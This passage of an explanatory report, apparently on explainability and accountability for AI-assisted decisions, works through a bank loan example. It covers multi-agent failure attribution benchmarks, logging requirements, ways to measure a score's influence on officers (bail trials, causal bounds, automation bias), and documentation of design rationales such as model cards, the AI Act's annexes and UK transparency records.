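| GPT-4o reads the whole log | 13.5 | 3.5 |
| Opus-5 reads the whole log | 46.4 | 22.4 |
| Opus-5 builds and searches a map | 55.2 | 29.3 |

Most of the gain seems to come from the newer model, although the studies may have worded their instructions differently. Even the best method is wrong about 45 per cent of the time on logs of at most ten steps, and about 70 per cent of the time on the longer logs from the hand-built system. A developer can use such a guess as a starting point, but a bank shouldn't put it in a letter to an applicant.

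Better records also help. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the logs in Who&When contain what each agent wrote but not what it received. Chen, Wang and colleagues judge that developers cannot reliably find the cause in at least 21 per cent of its cases. In their own collection of 220 failures, adding the inputs and a description of the system to the logs raised accuracy in identifying the step that caused the failure from 17 to 30 per cent, and rerunning suspected steps raised it to 33 per cent. For the loan agent, this means logging both names and dates of birth that the search agent saw, as well as the report it chose.

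The benchmarks also disagree on the right answer. If one agent makes up a fact and a later checker should have caught it, Chen and colleagues blame the checker, but under Zhang and colleagues' definition the first agent would normally be at fault because its mistake came earlier. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) accepts several valid answers for one failure, which seems appropriate for the case of the wrong credit report and the missed date of birth.

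A tool can also score highly because of how people labelled the data. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied agents that served simulated airline and shop customers. Most of the failing agents gave up without taking a harmful step, so the labels marked where they stopped. A rule that always named the last step, without reading anything, was right 67 to 96 per cent of the time. Replay could confirm a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures, and on those the last-step rule did little better than chance. A bank considering such a tool should ask how far it outperforms a rule this simple.

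Researchers can avoid doubtful labels by creating the failures deliberately. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe Who&When Pro, a newer collection of 12,326 failures, each made by inserting one error into a run, so the cause is known.

Both Who&When benchmarks contain only failures, but an applicant may also want to know why an agent correctly recommended refusal. Shah's and Mahale's methods can still apply in that case, where there is no mistake to find, because they measure what changes the outcome.

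### Four levels of record

Mahale specifies what a provider would have to keep before anyone could answer such questions, in twelve requirements grouped into levels that build on one another.

| Level | What the record contains | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0: filed today | Technical documentation, and logs in whatever detail the provider chooses | Monitoring the system as a whole |
| 1: reconstruction | Every step in order, with its type, inputs, outputs and the earlier step it relied on, plus the rule that produced the decision | Following the refusal back to the credit report |
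| 2: replay | The source of each random choice, the model's probabilities, the software and hardware, outside data as the agent saw it, and which tools are safe to rerun | Changing the report and measuring the difference |
| 3: contestable attribution | Records kept as long as the technical documentation, links between companies' records, and results that include their signs and the number of cases left out | Challenging the stated cause years later |

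Level 0 corresponds to the AI Act's own duties, and Mahale thinks most monitoring software already comes close to level 1. A bank with a loan agent could still overlook level 1's requirement that the rule determining the final decision not use a language model. If a second model reads the draft letter and judges whether it amounts to a refusal, variation in that model's judgments gets mixed up with the effect being studied. The bank can avoid this by making the agent enter "approve" or "refuse" in a field.

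At level 2, the provider has to classify every tool by whether it is safe to rerun. Searching a stored copy of the credit register is safe, but sending a letter is not. The replay program must skip unsafe tools and record each skip, or a reader could mistake an incomplete test for a complete one.

Much of this takes little storage. *AUDITA* (2026) proposes that each message between agents include the earlier messages it relied on, the model's identity and the starting number for the model's random choices. A signed message takes 393 bytes, and the full record of an incident takes about 118 kilobytes. The stored probabilities take much more space.

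No provider can reach level 3 alone if the bank, the software company and the language model's supplier each hold part of the record. Somebody has to be accountable for the whole run, or all three must use a common case number and document who holds which part. The logs would also have to be kept for ten years instead of six months. This would help an applicant who complains late, but it would also keep personal data for longer, and Mahale has not analysed whether data protection law allows that.

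Nobody has tested the specification on a live system, and no provider has tried to meet it. Mahale estimated the costs by reasoning rather than measurement, and the scores of −0.50 and zero come from an example he constructed with a known right answer. He stresses that a complete record would make attribution possible without making it accurate. A bank that buys a loan agent now could reasonably demand level 1 and the source of every random choice, since engineers cannot add that source afterwards. It has much less reason to pay for storing every probability until somebody shows on a real agent that this improves attribution.

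## How much did the AI influence the organisation's decision?

An AI output's influence is the difference it made to a decision, compared with what people would have decided without it. The bank told the applicant in its letter that officers depart from the policy in about one case in two hundred. That rate does not measure the score's influence, although many readers would assume it does, because it does not show what officers would have decided without the score. An officer who refuses an applicant with a score of 18 per cent may have followed the score, or may have looked at €14,000 of debt and two late payments and reached the same decision without relying on it.

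Suppose the bank hid the score from its officers for a month and checked how often their decisions matched the policy. If 95 per cent matched, the score normally changes about one decision in twenty; if 70 per cent matched, about three in ten. The figure in the letter would be the same in both cases, because officers who see the score follow the policy 99.5 per cent of the time.

Researchers made this comparison at bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses an arrested person's age and criminal record to estimate the risk that they will miss a court date or commit a new crime. It comes with a recommendation for either cash bail or release on a signed promise to return. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), court staff gave the judge the PSA only if the case number ended in an even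 digit.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports that the judge's decision matched the PSA's recommendation in 75.5 per cent of cases when the judge was shown the PSA, and in 69.9 per cent when the judge was not. Showing the PSA therefore raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, but an auditor who knew only the first figure might conclude that the PSA had determined three quarters of the decisions.

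### Weight of advice

When people estimate a number, psychologists often measure influence by how far they move towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If an officer first puts the risk of default at 40 per cent, sees a score of 60 and settles on 50, the officer has moved 10 of a possible 20 points, which gives a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means the officer ignored the advice, and 1 means the officer adopted it. The formula gives no result when the first estimate equals the advice, so it cannot measure the confidence an officer may well gain from a matching score.

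An average weight of 0.5 could mean that every officer moves halfway to the score, or that half of them copy it and the others ignore it. The same weight can also have different consequences for applicants. If the score is 18 per cent and the limit is 15, an officer with a weight of 0.5 who starts at 10 moves to 14 and still approves the loan, while one who starts at 14 moves to 16 and now refuses it.

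For yes-or-no decisions, researchers can count how often people switch after seeing the advice. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), participants used eleven facts about a loan applicant to decide alone whether the person was creditworthy before getting help from an AI system. The other bank in the loan example routinely collects the same kind of evidence, because its officers write down a provisional decision before seeing the score.

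*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, cites a laboratory study in which advice changed only 7 per cent of people's predictions. But asking officers to decide before they see the score can affect their final decision. Some will defend what they have already written, so the bank would underestimate the score's usual influence. Others may take less care over the provisional decision because they know a score is coming.

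### What a trial can show about one applicant

A randomised trial can measure the score's influence without provisional decisions. The bank shows officers the score for a random half of the applications and hides it for the rest. If officers refuse 20 per cent of applicants without the score and 30 per cent with it, showing the score raises refusals by 10 percentage points. But a refused applicant wants to know whether the score was decisive in their own case, which the trial can't establish.

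Nobody can observe the same officer deciding the same application for the first time both with and without the score. The trial does limit the possibilities, though. Out of every 100 applicants, let *b* be the number whom officers refuse only if they see the score, and *c* the number whom they refuse only if they don't. Some others, *a*, get a refusal either way. Then:

- *a* + *b* = 30, the refusals with the score;
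- *a* + *c* = 20, the refusals without it;
- so *b* = *c* + 10.

Since *c* must lie between 0 and 20, *b* must lie between 10 and 30. The two extremes and a case in the middle look like this:

| Out of 100 applicants | *c* = 0 | *c* = 10 | *c* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused either way | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Score turns approval into refusal | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Score turns refusal into approval | 0 | 10 | 20 |
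| Approved either way | 70 | 60 | 50 |
| Chance that the score was decisive for a refused applicant | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |

All three columns fit the trial's results perfectly, and a larger trial would not help choose between them. For one of the 30 applicants refused with the score, the probability that the score was decisive is between one third and 1.

The general formula comes from Tian and Pearl's *Probabilities of Causation* (2013), which first appeared in 2000. They define the probability of necessity as the chance that a result would not have occurred without a cause, given that both did occur. If *p* is the refusal rate with the score and *q* the rate without it, then in a randomised trial:

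max(0, *p* − *q*) / *p* ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min(*p*, 1 − *q*) / *p*

With the bank's figures, the lower bound is (0.3 − 0.2) / 0.3, or one third, and the upper bound is 0.3 / 0.3, or one. Tian and Pearl proved that nobody can narrow these bounds without more data or further assumptions.

One such assumption, which Tian and Pearl call monotonicity, is that the score never turns a refusal into an approval. That leaves only the first column, where *c* is 0, and the chance is exactly one third. Monotonicity is often reasonable in medicine, because a poison rarely cures anyone. It is doubtful for a credit score, because a good score can lead to approval for an applicant whose file looks weak.

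The bounds also matter in court. According to Tian and Pearl, judges have often treated a cause as legally responsible if it more than doubled the risk, since the probability of necessity is then above one half. Here the score raised the refusal rate by a factor of only 1.5, so neither the applicant nor the bank could show from this trial alone whether the score was more likely than not to have been decisive.

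### Narrowing the range

The bank can get much narrower bounds if it also uses what it knows about each applicant. *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) shows how such information narrows them. For the bank, the most useful fact is the score, which the software can calculate and log even when the officer doesn't see it.

Suppose 30 of every 100 applicants score above the limit. Officers who see the score refuse practically all of these 30 and nobody else, as the departure rate of one in two hundred implies. Officers who don't see it refuse 12 of the 30 and 8 of the 70 applicants below the limit. The overall refusal rates are still 30 per cent with the score and 20 per cent without it. But the range is now very narrow, because 18 of the 30 refused applicants would have got their loan if the score had been hidden. The chance that the score was decisive for someone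 like the applicant who scored 18 per cent is therefore about 60 per cent.

The score also led officers to approve eight people they would otherwise have refused, so assuming monotonicity would have given the bank the wrong answer of one third. The low departure rate is still useful, although it doesn't measure influence. It leaves little doubt about what officers do when they have the score, so the bank only has to find out what they would do without it.

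Even the 60 per cent figure applies to a group of applicants, and a particular officer might have refused this one for the debts alone. The bank could divide the group further, for instance by debt, as long as enough applicants remain in each part. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) uses partial knowledge of what causes what to narrow the bounds. In *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation*, Shu and Li (2026) proved the tightest possible bounds for decisions with more than two outcomes, such as a full loan, a smaller loan or a refusal.

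Such a trial can be small. With about 300 applications in each half, it would detect a rise from 20 to 30 per cent four times out of five. A bank that receives 1,000 applications a day would have enough in less than a day.

### Two bail trials with similar effects

In Dane County, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) at first appears to have had no influence on the judge's decisions. Imai and colleagues analysed 1,891 cases from the first year. The judge released 705 of 943 people on a signature bond without the PSA, and 705 of 948 with it. Imai and colleagues concluded that the PSA had little overall effect.

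When split by recommendation, the counts in the paper by Ben-Michael and colleagues show two opposite changes that almost cancel out in the total. Where the PSA recommended cash bail, the judge imposed it in 43 per cent of cases without seeing the recommendation and in 52 per cent after seeing it. Where it recommended release on a signature, cash bail fell from 15 to 11 per cent.

For people who got cash bail after the judge saw a recommendation for it, Tian and Pearl's formula gives a chance of between 16 and 100 per cent that the recommendation was decisive. The lower bound is itself uncertain because, with about 340 cases in each group, the true rise in cash bail could be anywhere from 1 to 16 percentage points.

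A second trial, in four Utah counties, was about five times as large. Judges there made the first decision from paper files, without a hearing. In *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026), which covers 9,855 cases, decisions matched the recommendation about 42 per cent of the time when judges did not see it and 48 per cent when they did. Releases without cash bail rose from 18 to 24 per cent.

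Showing the PSA raised agreement with it by about six points in both Utah and Dane County. Overall agreement was 48 per cent in Utah and 75 per cent in Dane County, which makes the Utah judges look as if they mostly ignored the PSA and the Dane County judge look fairly deferential, but almost all of that difference existed before anyone saw a recommendation.

Influencing a decision doesn't necessarily improve it. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the judge in Dane County made no fewer mistakes with the PSA than without it. They counted it as a mistake to set cash bail for someone who would have behaved well, or to release someone who would not.

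### Measuring influence without hiding the score

A bank that doesn't want to hide scores can compare applicants just above and just below its cutoff. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) did this for Virginia, where courts began using a risk score at sentencing in the early 2000s. Nonviolent offenders just below a cutoff got a recommendation for an alternative to jail or prison, and those just above it didn't. The two groups were otherwise very similar, but those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter.

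Judges still relied heavily on their own judgement. Fewer than half of the offenders recommended for an alternative received one, and judges were often lenient with young defendants despite their high scores. Overall incarceration of nonviolent offenders did not change, because longer sentences for some offset shorter ones for others. Judges also appeared to use the score less over time.

The bank could run this analysis on its existing log by comparing applicants with scores of 14.9 and 15.1 per cent. Refusals would jump from almost none to almost all, which would show that the advice strongly affects decisions near the limit. But the analysis compares advice to refuse with advice to approve, and the refusal rate of officers given no advice might fall anywhere between the two. It also can't show how much the advice affects decisions about applicants with scores of 5 or 40 per cent.

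Another approach is to vary which score people see. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind at a selective American university, which had two equally accurate models for predicting admission. The models placed over 70 per cent of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each of 19,545 applications, admissions officers saw the score from one model, chosen at random. A more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission, even when the models disagreed strongly.

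This design is fairer to applicants than showing a false score, because both scores are equally good. But it doesn't measure the effect of having scores at all. At that university, officers could use the scores to decide which files to read first, and no score triggered a recommendation to reject. A bank with a firm limit at 15 per cent should expect a much larger effect.

### Automation bias and its opposite

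Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's advice even when available information shows it is wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it, as when an officer overlooks a forged payslip because the score is low. In a commission error, the person acts on wrong advice, as when the model received the wrong income and an officer refuses the applicant without checking it against the form in the file. Earlier research linked the bias to complex tasks and time pressure, and found less of it when people had to answer for their decisions.

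A software fault let De-Arteaga and colleagues study real errors. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate, with the help of a risk score from 1 to 20. For a time, the software miscalculated some of the model's inputs, so workers saw wrong scores. The researchers later calculated the correct scores and analysed 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

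The county investigated about 45 per cent of reports in both periods, probably because it investigates as many as it has staff for. But its choice of cases changed, and the rate for the highest-risk group rose from 58 to 71 per cent. Workers also used their own judgement. They opened an investigation in 66 per cent of cases where the screen labelled it mandatory, but in only 57 per cent where the fault had caused the label. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose true score was higher and about 30 per cent of the rest.

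These workers may never have noticed that a score was wrong. They also had the call and the county's records, so a high-risk family would have looked high-risk whatever its score. This still protected children from the fault, but it depended on workers who read the records and had learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. Loan applicants have no such protection if the loan officer reads only the score.

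The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, makes people reject advice that would have helped them. In the summer of 2023, researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose whom to hire or lend to. Some decided alone, some had advice from a system that ignored gender and nationality, and others had advice from a system that favoured men and Germans (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

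Participants followed the fair and the discriminatory system equally often. Even when the system graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. The discriminatory system still influenced their choices. Participants who decided alone slightly favoured women, while those who received its advice favoured men. A supervisor who saw only how often people overrode the system might have concluded that human oversight was working. The EU Policy Lab (2025), which summarised the study for the Commission, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

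### Do explanations help reviewers catch errors?

Showing officers the reasons for a score may not help them spot a bad one. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) tested the effect of explanations on people who judged whether reviews were positive or negative and answered questions from a law school entrance test, with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. The AI's advice improved their results, but adding explanations brought no further improvement. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

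Later work is somewhat more encouraging. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues asked people to solve mazes with an AI system's help. Explanations that made checking the system's answer much easier than solving the maze alone led people to accept fewer wrong answers. People seem to weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from it.

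In the experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues, both the fair and the discriminatory system came with explanations. The screen showed how much each characteristic had counted, and the researchers told participants that relying on the discriminatory system might lead them to discriminate. Participants still followed it as often as the fair one. Since everyone who received advice also received an explanation, the study can't show whether the explanations reduced or increased discrimination, but they clearly did not stop it.

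For the bank, this suggests showing officers facts they can check quickly. If the screen shows "income used: €1,300" beside the figure from the application form, an officer can spot the swapped digits immediately. A statement that debts raised the estimate most is much harder to check and may only make the score more persuasive. The bank can test this by planting errors in practice files and comparing how many errors officers find with and without the explanation.

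### Influence grows or fades with use

Most trials treat an officer's first decision with a score like the five-hundredth. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of such tools and found that only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over time. They propose measuring four effects separately. They define them by what happens to the people affected, such as patients, but the same comparisons work for refusals. Suppose the bank found these rates:

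| Officer's experience | Applicants refused |
|---|---|
| Has never had the score | 20 per cent |
| Sees the score today for the first time | 24 per cent |
| Has seen the score on every file for a year | 30 per cent |
| Had the score for a year, but not today | 26 per cent |

The immediate effect, the rise when an officer first gets the score, is 4 points. The habituation effect adds another 6 points as officers come to rely on the score, which makes the global effect 10 points. The skilling effect is the difference between the last row and the first, here 6 points. Officers who have worked with the score for a year refuse more people even when they can't see the score.

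This can badly distort a trial. If the bank hides the score on random files from experienced officers, it compares 30 per cent with 26 and reports an influence of 4 points, although the true difference from a bank without the score is 10 points. The trial in Dane County also alternated between showing and hiding the PSA, so it might have understated the influence in the same way. Its researchers looked for such carry-over and found none, but Wang and Baiocchi note that the test may have been too weak to detect it.

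Their remedy is to randomise officers instead of files. Some officers always have the score, some never do, some start using it on different dates, and some stop on different dates. The last group matters most for testing whether officers lose skills. If they approve more loans that later default than colleagues who never had the score, they have probably become worse at reading a file. Without this test, the bank might not discover the problem until the scoring software fails.

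### From one officer to the whole bank

Hiding the score from officers tests only part of a scoring system's effect on a bank's decisions, because many applications may never reach an officer. If the software approves everyone who scores below 5 per cent and refuses everyone who scores above 40, a trial among officers covers only the cases in between. To learn how many of the automatic decisions officers would have made differently, the bank would have to send them a random sample of those applications without the score. At the university in the study by Lee and colleagues, officers made every decision, but the scores could still affect which applicants got attention early.

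Someone also has to set the limit. If the bank lowers it from 20 to 15 per cent, officers may still depart from the policy in one case in two hundred while many more applicants are refused loans. A target can have a similar effect, because an officer whose manager expects 95 per cent of decisions to match the policy will hesitate to make an exception, even when the score is unconvincing. Research on a police department and a criminal court, cited by Lee and colleagues, found that algorithmic tools tended to move discretion to less visible parts of the organisation instead of removing it.

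Staff cuts can limit what a trial that hides the score shows. Suppose the bank once had twelve officers who spent half an hour on each file, and now has four who spend nine minutes. Officers in the trial still have only nine minutes, so their decisions differ from those the bank would make if it had never bought the system, when it would probably have kept the other eight officers. The trial makes the right comparison for an applicant who wants to know how the score affected the decision on the day, but not for the question in the 2019 Guidelines, which concerned the organisation's decision-making as a whole.

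A score can have the opposite effect on an organisation's decisions from the one intended. In Virginia, a separate score for sex offenders could only authorise longer sentences for those at high risk, yet Stevenson and Doleac found that their sentences fell on average after its introduction, which nobody could have predicted from the model or the written policy. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have protected judges from political blame for leniency.

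A staggered roll-out can capture some of these wider effects. If the bank has 40 branches, it can introduce the system in ten of them each quarter, in random order. Suppose the refusal rate in the first ten rises from 20 to 30 per cent, while the rate in the branches still waiting for the system rises from 20 to 23 per cent because the economy has worsened. The system then accounts for about 7 percentage points of the rise, including the effects of new routines and staffing in each branch.

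The comparison has limits even when the bank does it well. Head office may change its credit limits or advertising for all branches at once because of the new system, and comparing branches won't show these effects. Refused applicants may also try a branch that doesn't have the system yet, which would distort the comparison. And once the last branches have the system, there are none left to compare them with, so the bank can't use the roll-out to measure what happens after officers have used the score for five years.

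To measure the influence on the whole organisation, the bank would need a copy of itself that never bought the system. Other banks without the system have different customers, staff and funding, and comparing the bank with its own past mixes the system's effect with everything else that changed. The Virginia study partly solved this problem by comparing offenders covered by the new score with offenders who weren't, before and after its introduction. A bank could do the same if it uses the system to score personal loans but not small business loans. It should still present the result as an estimate.

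### Recording what the officer saw and did

A bank that has to explain a score's role in one decision, as Article 86 requires, can't run a trial for each applicant. It needs records of how the officer used the score. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs and model versions are too thin for this. Serious failures often come from unclear roles, careless delegation or oversight that exists only on paper. The paper proposes a minimum log that also covers:

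- when authority passes between the person and the system;
- the system's declared role, and the role it plays in practice;
- the points at which a person was supposed to check it;
- attempts to correct a misunderstanding or error;
- signs of whether people and system relied on the same facts;
- who owned the final decision.

The second item would be especially useful for the loan, because the bank's policy describes the score as advice, but the log would show that officers followed it in 199 cases out of 200. The paper illustrates the format with an invented hiring process and with *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian case about an airline chatbot that misinformed a passenger about a refund. It interprets Article 12 to mean that logs without this information do not comply. That is an ambitious legal interpretation, since the article's three purposes don't mention the human decision, but recording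 this information is still sound advice for a bank.

*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) points out that a log of actions cannot show whether a person was able to intervene unless it also records whether someone had the authority and enough time to stop the action. *Human–AI Interactions as First-Class Data* (2026) treats each exchange as a change from one state of the work to the next, and records how the user assessed the AI's response. The assessment may be a comment, an edit or a decision to abandon the suggestion. In the loan case, an officer who corrects the income after seeing a surprising score has assessed that score, even without commenting on it.

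Such a record can sometimes settle the question of influence by itself. If the officer entered a final refusal at 14:30 and first opened the score at 14:32, the score did not cause the refusal. If the officer opened the score before refusing, the record proves much less. A trace may show that the score was on the screen for nine minutes and the payslips were open for forty seconds, but the officer may have been on the telephone for most of those nine minutes. Written reasons help, but an officer may leave out the score because citing the debts seems more professional.

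Even a full trace doesn't show what the officer would have decided without the score, but the bank can estimate this by combining three kinds of record. It can ask officers for a provisional decision on some files before they see the score, hide the score on a random sample of others, and have a few officers always work without it. The bank must mark these files in the log. Otherwise, an analyst two years later might mistake a refusal made without the score for one of the many where the officer saw the score and agreed with it.

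## Can an organisation explain why it designed and deployed the system as it did?

A refused applicant could still ask why the limit is 15 per cent, or why the bank uses software to score people, even if the bank has measured how much the score affects its decisions. People made those choices before anyone applied, and the bank can report their reasons if it recorded them. Training also produced features of the system that nobody chose, so nobody had a reason for them.

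### Choices and learned patterns

The software company chose which past loans the model would learn from and which outcome it would predict. The bank chose the limit and decided that an officer would take the final decision.

The limit is the easiest of these to explain. Suppose the bank used to earn €2,000 on a typical loan if the borrower repaid it and lose €8,000 if the borrower defaulted. If *p* is the chance of default, the expected profit was:

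(1 − *p*) × €2,000 − *p* × €8,000

The bank's expected profit on a loan was zero when the applicant's probability of default was 20 per cent, so it refused applicants above that limit. Then the bank's cost of borrowing rose by €500 per loan. It now earns €1,500 if a loan is repaid and loses €8,500 if the borrower defaults, so the break-even point is 1,500 / (1,500 + 8,500), or 15 per cent. This calculation is a design rationale, a reason for choosing one limit over its alternatives. An auditor can check it, and an applicant can dispute it, for instance by arguing that the bank recovers more from defaulters than it assumes.

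Suppose that in version 3.2 each late payment raises the estimate by 2.4 percentage points, as much as €3,000 of debt does. Training set that figure to fit the past loans best, and nobody at the software company chose it. The company can explain that the weight arose because earlier borrowers with late payments defaulted more often, but it can't explain why it preferred 2.4 points to 1.5, because it never compared them. If a manager tells the applicant that the company weighs late payments heavily "because they show poor discipline", that is a theory about borrowers, not a reason the company acted on.

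The company should still be able to explain its own choices. If the past loans date from a recession, when many reliable people lost their jobs and paid late, whoever chose those years should be able to defend the choice. Once an engineer notices the weight and leaves it in the model, keeping it is also a decision the company should be able to explain. "The model learned it" is therefore a full answer only for patterns that nobody has found, and even then the company should be able to explain what it looked for before it sold the model. With a language model, far more of the behaviour comes from training, so the provider has fewer reasons to give.

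### Which documents ask for reasons?

Researchers designed the first of these documents for other researchers and engineers. Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets in 2018, modelled on the sheets that accompany electronic components. In a datasheet, a dataset's creators explain why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned the data, and what others should or shouldn't use it for. Mitchell and colleagues followed in 2019 with model cards, short documents on a model's intended uses and its performance for different groups. A model card should also give the developer's reasons for choosing those performance measures and the reason for the value of any decision threshold. In the loan example, the bank sets the threshold, so the software company's card might not include the reason for its value.

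AI companies also publish system cards, which cover a model together with its filters and other safeguards. These cards have no common template and consist mostly of test results. Standards bodies are working on common forms for datasets and models. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI datasets* (2025), an outline from the US standards agency, includes templates but is meant to be more of a general guide than a detailed examination of every field.

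Annex IV of the AI Act goes further on design, requiring the provider's technical documentation to include "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made", what the system is designed to optimise, and any trade-offs made to meet the Act's requirements. The software company would have to explain, for example, why it trained the model to predict default within two years instead of five.

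The bank has a separate duty under Article 27, which will apply from December 2027. Public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that score credit or price life and health insurance must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. The bank must describe the process in which it will use the score, how long and how often it will use it, the people this is likely to affect, the specific risks of harm to them, the human oversight, and what it will do if something goes wrong, but it doesn't have to give its reason for using the system. It must send the results to the market surveillance authority.

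Canada requires federal departments to explain why they want to automate administrative decisions. Before automating, they must complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The answers produce an impact level from I to IV, and higher levels bring stricter safeguards. The team must give its reasons for introducing automation, such as a backlog of cases or lower costs. It must also say whether the department considered a process without automation, why the department preferred automation, and what would happen if it didn't deploy the system.

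The British equivalent is the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), a template that public bodies fill in and publish. The UK government's guidance, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), covers the expected benefits, the previous process, the alternatives considered and the tool's place in the decision. An early version, the *Algorithmic transparency data standard*, had one field for either the alternatives or the previous process. Each now has its own field, so a department can no longer describe the previous process instead of the alternatives.

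| Document | Who writes it | Reasons it covers | Alternatives to using the system | Place in the decision process | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Creator of the dataset | Why the dataset exists | No | No | Usually anyone who gets the data |
| Model card | Developer of the model | Choice of performance measures and thresholds | No | Only intended uses | Usually the public |
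| Annex IV documentation | Provider | Key design choices, assumptions and trade-offs | No | Partly, through intended purpose and human oversight | Authorities |
| Article 27 assessment | Some deployers, including banks that score credit | None | No | Yes | The authority receives the results |
| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Federal department | Why it wants automation | Yes | Yes | The public |
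| UK transparency record | Public body | Expected benefits and why it uses the tool | Yes | Yes | The public, except for withheld fields |

The 2019 pilot list included a question about why an organisation deployed its system, but ALTAI dropped that question. Under the two EU documents, an authority could learn why the software company designed the model as it did and how the bank uses it, but not why the bank wanted it. Only the Canadian and British forms require a description of the alternatives, and neither form applies to a private bank.

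The British guidance contains a good example of such an account, about an invented council that uses software to allocate school places. The council considered keeping its spreadsheets but decided against it because the process depended on one experienced member of staff. The account also lists a saving of four weeks' work for five employees. A parent reading this can disagree with the council, for instance by suggesting that it train a second person.

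### A real record from the UK

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs most of the British benefits system, published a record in December 2025 that resembles the loan example. *Universal Credit Advances Model* describes a model that estimates how likely a request for an advance on a first benefit payment is to be fraudulent. An employee reviews the requests the model rates as high-risk and approves or declines them.

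DWP explains well how the tool fits into the process. Employees don't see the risk rating or learn that the model selected the case, and DWP mixes in a control group of randomly chosen requests. This protects claimants from employees who would trust a high score too readily. The control group also lets DWP compare the model with random selection, and DWP reports that the model is around three times more effective at identifying fraud risk. The comparison depends on what employees decided, so it would miss any fraud they missed.

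The record's statement that the model makes no automated decisions is too broad. The record also compares the flagged requests with others that are "approved automatically", so a low rating appears to let a request through without human review. Refusals matter most to claimants, and an employee always makes those decisions.

DWP's reasons for using the model are partly convincing. It paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion in 2024/25. Previously, every claimant had to attend an appointment in person before receiving one, so checking only risky requests is clearly quicker for honest claimants. DWP also says the model helped to more than halve the estimated scale of the fraud. That is harder to assess, because other controls also contributed and the estimate of fraud and error for 2024/25 ranges from zero to £60 million.

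Under "alternatives considered", DWP wrote only that its other fraud controls complement the tool and are not alternatives to it. This doesn't explain why DWP chose a trained model over a few fixed rules or more random checks. DWP also gave no reason in the record for the risk level at which a request goes to an employee, the equivalent of the bank's 15 per cent.

DWP withheld 17 fields under the law enforcement exemption in section 31 of the Freedom of Information Act. They include the model's version and architecture, how often DWP uses it, and nearly everything about the training data. Another DWP record, *Urgent Journal Messages*, covers a tool that flags messages from claimants who may be at risk of harm. It has only one sentence on alternatives, stating that DWP considered large language models and doesn't currently use them.

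### How well do organisations fill in the forms?

Developers often describe how they built a model and leave out how well it works. In 2024, Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Developers filled in the section on training most consistently and most often neglected the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation. A bank choosing a model would probably need the sections on limitations and evaluation most.

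The largest AI companies have become less willing to take part in outside assessments. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) presents the third edition of an index that scores the developers of large general-purpose models on 100 indicators. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the average score was 41, down 17 points from 2024. The two averages are not directly comparable because the researchers had made the indicators stricter. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Only 30 per cent of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74 per cent, and the stricter indicators don't obviously explain that drop.

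Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, scored zero for disclosing information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses received around five times as many points as the rest for disclosing how they build their models, perhaps because business customers ask more questions before they buy. The index measures disclosure, so a company could score well even if the reasons it disclosed were poor.

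Making the records compulsory clearly increased the number published in the UK. The government launched the standard in November 2021. In May 2025, Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) counted 59 published records, 53 of them from the previous twelve months. *Designing transparency for government AI* counts 125 by April 2026. A minister's answer in November 2025, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025), said there were "over 36", which was far too low by then.

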